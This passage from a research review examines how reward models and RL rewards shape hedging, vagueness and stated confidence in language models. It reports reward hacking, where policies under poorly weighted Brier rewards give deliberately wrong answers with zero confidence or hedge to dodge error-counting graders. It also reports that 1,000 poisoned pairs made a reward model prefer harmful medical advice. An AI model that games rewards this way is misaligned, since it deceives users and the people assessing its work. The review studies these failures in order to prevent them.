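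The researchers also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with the choices that people and reward models made on the counterfactual test pairs. A correlation of 0 means the feature does not help predict the choice, and 1 or −1 means it predicts the choice perfectly. Across the five features, the correlation averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's. But the signs are opposite, so on average the models favoured features that people slightly disliked. Amplification of a human preference can explain the result for lists, which people also liked, but can't by itself explain why the models favoured features they disliked. The −0.12 figure also comes from different people than the raters who labelled the training data, so the two groups may have had different tastes.

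Vagueness is the most relevant of the five features here, and amplification seems to explain it poorly. The paper plots its correlations without giving the numbers, but reports that the human correlation was about the same in the training sample as on the test pairs. On the test pairs, people chose vague answers much less often than the reward models did, so the training labels probably did not favour vagueness either. This is evidence against the idea that reward models score vague answers highly because raters accepted them, although vagueness may have appeared alongside features that raters did like, such as lists or wide coverage.

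These correlations can't prove that the training data caused the reward models' preferences, but an experiment shows how easily new data can change them. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took a Skywork reward model trained on 26 million pairs and trained it on 1,000 more, in which the chosen response gave harmful medical advice. In a test covering eight subjects, from law to sport, the model never preferred the harmful response before this extra training, but preferred it in 87.6% of pairs afterwards. The harmful and sound responses were matched for hedging, so hedging is unlikely to explain the change.

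Puri and Prakash also trained a separate copy on 1,000 pairs in which both responses gave sound medical advice and the chosen one was more polite. This copy still scored sound advice above harmful advice in about 90% of pairs, but the average margin fell from 37 points to 3. Training on politeness had changed how the model scored harmful advice relative to sound advice, so a preference about wording may have effects that counting words would not reveal.

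### Preference data and scope

No published audit of preference data appears to have counted quantifiers or generics. Zhou and colleagues searched for expressions of certainty and doubt, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o label vagueness, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* covers length, toxicity, refusals, tone, sentiment and politeness. None of these measures would show whether raters prefer "patients benefit" to "most patients in the trial benefited".

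Quantifiers would be fairly easy to count. Researchers could look for pairs in which both responses make the same claim but one uses "all" and the other "most", and record which one the rater chose. A language model would have to check the matches, because phrases like "most importantly" and "all right" don't quantify a claim. Reliably detecting a preference as slight as 54.5% to 45.5% would take about 1,000 such pairs, or just over 1% of the 80,000 pairs in the Skywork collection that Bharadwaj and colleagues sampled.

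Generics are harder to find because no single word marks them. The coding scheme Peters and Chin-Yee used for summaries could help. The researchers would also have to check the evidence behind each claim, because choosing "all" over "most" is a mistake only when the evidence supports no more than "most".

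## Changing the grader or the reward

A developer who finds that a reward model favours vague or overconfident answers can retrain it on new preference pairs, adjust its scores before using them to train the policy, or, for questions with known answers, replace it with a formula. Researchers have tried all three, mostly to correct vagueness or misplaced certainty.

### Retraining on rewritten responses

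After finding that reward models favour vague answers, Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the preference by *counterfactual data augmentation*, which adds rewritten examples to the training data:

1. GPT-4o labels both responses in existing preference pairs as vague or not vague.
2. The researchers keep the pairs in which neither response is vague.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected response to make it vague.
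4. The original chosen response and the vague rejected one form a new pair.
5. The researchers train the existing reward model further on 1,000 of these pairs.

They did the same for four other features, with 500 to 1,000 new pairs each. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | How often the model chose the version with more of it | Disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
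| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Disagreement rose slightly for flattery and structure, but both intervals include zero, so the rises may be due to chance. Before the retraining, the reward models favored lists about as much as people did, and flattery slightly less, so the new pairs had no bias toward either one to correct. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

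The improvement on vagueness is large, but GPT-4o wrote the vague responses for both training and testing from the same instructions, so the reward models may have learned to recognise that style of vagueness and still favour other styles. The researchers also did not train a policy with the corrected models.

GPT-4o was instructed to mention more topics in less detail, so the reward model learned nothing about quantifiers from the new pairs. A developer could adapt the method to quantifiers by changing "most patients" to "all patients" in rejected responses. But if "all" appeared only in rejected responses, the reward model could learn to penalise the word even when all 100 patients benefited. The training data would also need pairs in which "all" is correct and the rejected response says "most".

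### Rewarding confidence only in good answers

Leng and colleagues found that reward models give higher rewards to answers with high confidence scores, even when the answers are bad. They proposed two corrections based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for training a policy against a reward model. PPO-M changes the reward model, and PPO-C changes how the reward is calculated.

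PPO-M works as follows:

1. The researchers select preference pairs in which the chosen response is clearly better, and add a prompt that asks for a confidence score from 0 to 10.
2. They make two copies of each response, one with a random high score and one with a random low score.
3. They train an existing reward model further to minimise

loss = −ln σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − ln σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

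4. They train the policy against the new reward model, and ask for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts.

Here σ uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is small when the reward model scores chosen responses higher with high confidence than with low confidence, and rejected responses the other way round. The loss doesn't include a comparison between chosen and rejected responses, so a new reward model couldn't learn from it which answers are good, and the method therefore starts from an existing model.

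PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged:

1. The policy gives an answer and a confidence score, which the researchers rescale to a number *s* between 0 and 1.
2. They remove the confidence score, and the reward model scores the rest of the response. Call this r.
3. They keep a running average, A, of recent scores. Each update gives 10% of the weight to the newest batch.
4. The policy receives

reward = r + 2 × (r − A) × (s − 0.5)

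If the running average is 1, the rewards for a good and a bad answer are:

| Score without confidence | Confidence 0 | Confidence 5 | Confidence 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The formula has two weaknesses. First, the reward is linear in *s*, so the best choice is always 0 or 10, and a policy should claim full confidence whenever its expected score is even slightly above average. Second, the formula counts an answer with an above-average score as good, even if the answer is false. The running average also covers many prompts, whereas the Bradley–Terry formula compares only responses to the same prompt, so an answer may count as good because its prompt tends to get high scores.

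Even so, both methods brought stated confidence closer to accuracy. The table gives the calibration error for Llama3-8B when it answered without reasoning first:

| Test set | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Professional Knowledge | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Object Counting | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
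| GSM8K | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, the model was right only 10% to 12% of the time and remained extremely overconfident under every method.

A model can lower its calibration error by being less confident about everything, which doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. Leng and colleagues therefore also measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the tests above, PPO-M and PPO-C scored between 0.49 and 0.61. PPO-M did better than ordinary PPO on three test sets and worse on the other three, so most of the gain in calibration probably came from lower confidence overall.

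PPO-M and PPO-C had small side effects. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation marked out of 10, Llama3-8B scored 8.00 with ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. Accuracy changed by less than three percentage points on every test set in the table.

Leng and colleagues also added the PPO-M loss to direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Mistral-7B's calibration error on TruthfulQA fell from 0.29 to 0.10. Training on the same pairs without the new loss lowered it to 0.21, so the extra data accounts for about two-fifths of the improvement. In all of these experiments, the model stated its confidence as a number at the end of the answer, and none tested hedges such as "I think".

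### Penalising hedges by counting them

A grader that counts errors can encourage a policy to hedge. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes this problem in training a model to write long image captions. A judge lists the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, checks each one against the image, and counts the errors in each caption. A policy could avoid errors by writing "red or brown" whenever it was unsure of a colour.

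The paper uses two defences. The judge's instructions count a hedge as an error if the image clearly supports a definite claim, but not if the image is ambiguous. A program then counts hedging phrases and multiplies the reward by

e^(−0.1 × excess hedges)

A caption can include one hedge for every 90 words without penalty. One extra hedge lowers the reward by about 10%, and five extra hedges lower it by 39%.

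The program does not process the image, so it treats warranted and needless hedges alike. Suppose a 180-word caption of a blurred photograph contains five reasonable hedges. Two incur no penalty, and the other three reduce the reward by 26%. If neither caption contains an error, the penalty lowers the reward from 0.5 to 0.37.

The policy could replace the three excess hedges with definite guesses. If the judge lists ten differences, each serious error lowers the reward by 0.05 points, so the reward would be 0.35 if all three guesses were wrong and 0.40 if only two were. Guessing would raise the average reward if each guess had more than about a 14% chance of being right. The penalty for excess hedges can therefore undo the judge's allowance for ambiguous images.

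The list of phrases also includes "about", "around" and "approximately", which often describe a quantity rather than the writer's doubt. The caption "about 80 people" may be more accurate than "80 people", but "about" counts as one of the hedges allowed without penalty.

In the experiment, the penalty cut hedging phrases from 1.75% of words to 0.89%. The penalty allowed one free hedge per 90 words, or 1.1%, so the average caption ended up just within the limit. The effect on accuracy was mixed. On 160 test images, false claims fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, while missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. With the penalty, captions on a larger validation set had 0.68 more errors than the reference, compared with 0.52 more without it. The paper does not report how many of the removed hedges were warranted.

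### Scoring stated probabilities

A *proper scoring rule* rewards a hedge when it is warranted, because the best strategy under such a rule is to state one's true probability. A simple example is

score = 1 − (outcome − stated probability)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the score is 1 minus the Brier score. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average score is 0.79 for saying 70%, 0.75 for saying 50% and 0.70 for claiming certainty. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the stated probability is *q*, the average score is

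1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so any exaggeration or understatement lowers the average. Without the squaring, exaggeration could raise it. If the score were 1 minus the absolute difference between the outcome and the stated probability, a claim with a 70% chance of being true would average 0.58 when stated at 70% and 0.70 when stated as certain.

Used alone as a reward, this rule has a serious flaw. A policy could give an answer that it knows is wrong, state a probability of 0%, and earn a perfect 1. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. The method introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) avoids it by adding a point for a correct answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) gives the reward as

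reward = outcome − (outcome − stated probability)²

An honest policy then earns p² on average, which is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be right. The balance between the two terms matters, as the average rewards for an honest policy show:

| Chance that the answer is right | Probability score alone | Correctness minus Brier score | Correctness minus twice the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
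| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 70% | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

In the last column, a policy that is only 30% sure does better by answering wrongly on purpose. Tan and colleagues prove that the Brier term is safe only if its weight is no greater than that of correctness. They also found that policies trained with unsafe rewards sometimes learned to give deliberately wrong answers to selected questions in real datasets.

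*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from wrong-answer penalties like those proposed for answer keys. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1, where *t* is a confidence threshold. If the policy answers whenever its stated confidence is above *t*, averaging the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the formula above. Under this averaged reward, the policy has to report its confidence instead of only deciding whether it is high enough to answer.

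Later work changes how models learn or output these numbers. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score directly to the probabilities a model assigns to different confidence levels. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence levels a model outputs during its reasoning.

Turning a confidence score into natural wording is a separate step. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a list of hedges, each with a distribution of how confident it sounds to a group of language models. Another model then rewrites the answer to match the chosen hedges, under instructions to keep the meaning and adjust only the tone. This model could turn "the drug helps all patients" into "the drug probably helps all patients", but changing "all" to "most" would violate its instructions.

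### Scoring prose by a reader's forecasts

A paragraph may contain many claims, and its author may express confidence in words instead of numbers. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, score such text by how well it helps a reader to answer a question:

1. The researchers take a trivia question with a known answer, and a language model turns it into a request for a paragraph on the topic.
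2. The policy writes the paragraph without seeing the original question.
3. A reader sees the paragraph and the question, and gives a probability to each possible answer.
4. The policy's reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability the reader assigns to the correct answer, which is −0.36 at 70% and −2.30 at 10%. The logarithm is also a proper scoring rule, so a policy that is 70% sure does best if its wording leads the reader to forecast 70%.

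Deliberate errors don't increase this reward, because it depends on the correct answer rather than on whichever answer the policy gave. Needless hedging doesn't increase it either, because a paragraph that leaves every possibility open gives the reader little reason to favour the correct one.

Before the reward training, the policy has to learn to express different levels of confidence. Band and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs in response to each request. A stronger model combined them into one summary, with a confidence level for each claim based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs gave one answer and 5% gave another, the summary would present the first as very likely and mention the second as a possibility. The researchers then trained Llama on these summaries. Human readers would have been too slow for the reward training, so the researchers used two smaller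 models instead, one to find the possible answers in a paragraph and the other to assign probabilities to them.

The final model was much better calibrated than versions trained only to be factual, and at least as accurate. This was true with human and simulated readers on trivia questions, and with simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. Its calibration was comparable to GPT-4's, although it had far less factual knowledge. The readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so the results may not hold for people who combine a text with their own beliefs.

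The reward also has no direct effect on claims that don't help to answer the question. In a biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the trained model gave 75% confidence to a claim about the teams he had worked for. But it was "certain" that he had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars, a claim so vague that few questions could show it to be wrong.

*LoVeC* (2025) covers more of the text by having the model give a confidence score for every statement. A fact checker assesses each statement, and the reward depends on how well the scores match the results. The paper adds a reward for informativeness so the model can't do well just by making a few safe statements. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues mention Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, another 2025 approach, which improved the calibration of hedges through further training.

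### Why accurate confidence does not settle scope

In the trial where 80 of 100 patients benefited, a policy could state with full confidence that "most" patients did or that "some" did. The reward that combines correctness with the Brier score would be 1 either way, so it doesn't favor "most", the more useful claim.

When the policy is uncertain about the result, the same reward favours the weaker claim. If it gives a 90% probability that most patients benefited and a 99% probability that some did, its average reward would be 0.81 for claiming "most" and 0.98 for claiming "some". This isn't a problem when the question fixes what the policy has to answer, but in longer text the policy can choose which claims to make.

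In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how rewarding only supported claims can reduce useful content. They trained Qwen3-4B with several rewards and measured how many answers had no unsupported sentences. They also scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it covered a list of key points written for that question.

| Reward | Answers fully supported | Coverage of key points | Factual sentences per answer |
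|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Support, number of supported sentences, and preference | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Key points only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support and key points | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 |
| Support, key points and preference | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

"Preference" is a small bonus given when a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers became shorter and covered less. Rewarding the number of supported sentences made the answers longer but did not restore the missing points. Only the two rewards that combined support with key points improved on the original model in both support and coverage, though they produced less than half the gain in support that rewarding support alone did.

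A list of key points might not distinguish "most" from "some". If the key point is "states whether patients benefited", both wordings meet it. The key point would have to be "states what share of patients benefited".

Band and colleagues' method suggests another way to reward informative quantifiers. Suppose the question is how many of the 100 patients benefited, and the reader gives equal probability to every result that fits the text:

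| Text | Results that fit | Probability given to 80 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eighty of the 100 patients benefited | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Most of the 100 patients benefited | 50 | 2% | −3.9 |
| Some of the 100 patients benefited | 100 | 1% | −4.6 |
| All of the 100 patients benefited | 1 | 0% | Minus infinity |

This puts the wordings in the right order. The reward for "all" would be very low but finite if the reader allowed for people using the word loosely. The reward for "patients benefited" would depend on how the reader interprets generics. Band and colleagues did not test questions like this, so the table only illustrates how their reward could apply to scope.

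Even this reward would miss claims that extend a result to people the evidence doesn't cover. "Eighty of the 100 patients in the trial benefited" and "80% of patients benefit" lead to the same forecast about the trial, so they would earn the same reward. Asking about patients elsewhere would help only if someone had studied them, because otherwise there is no correct answer to score against. A grader would have to check that each claim states its population and that the evidence covers that population.
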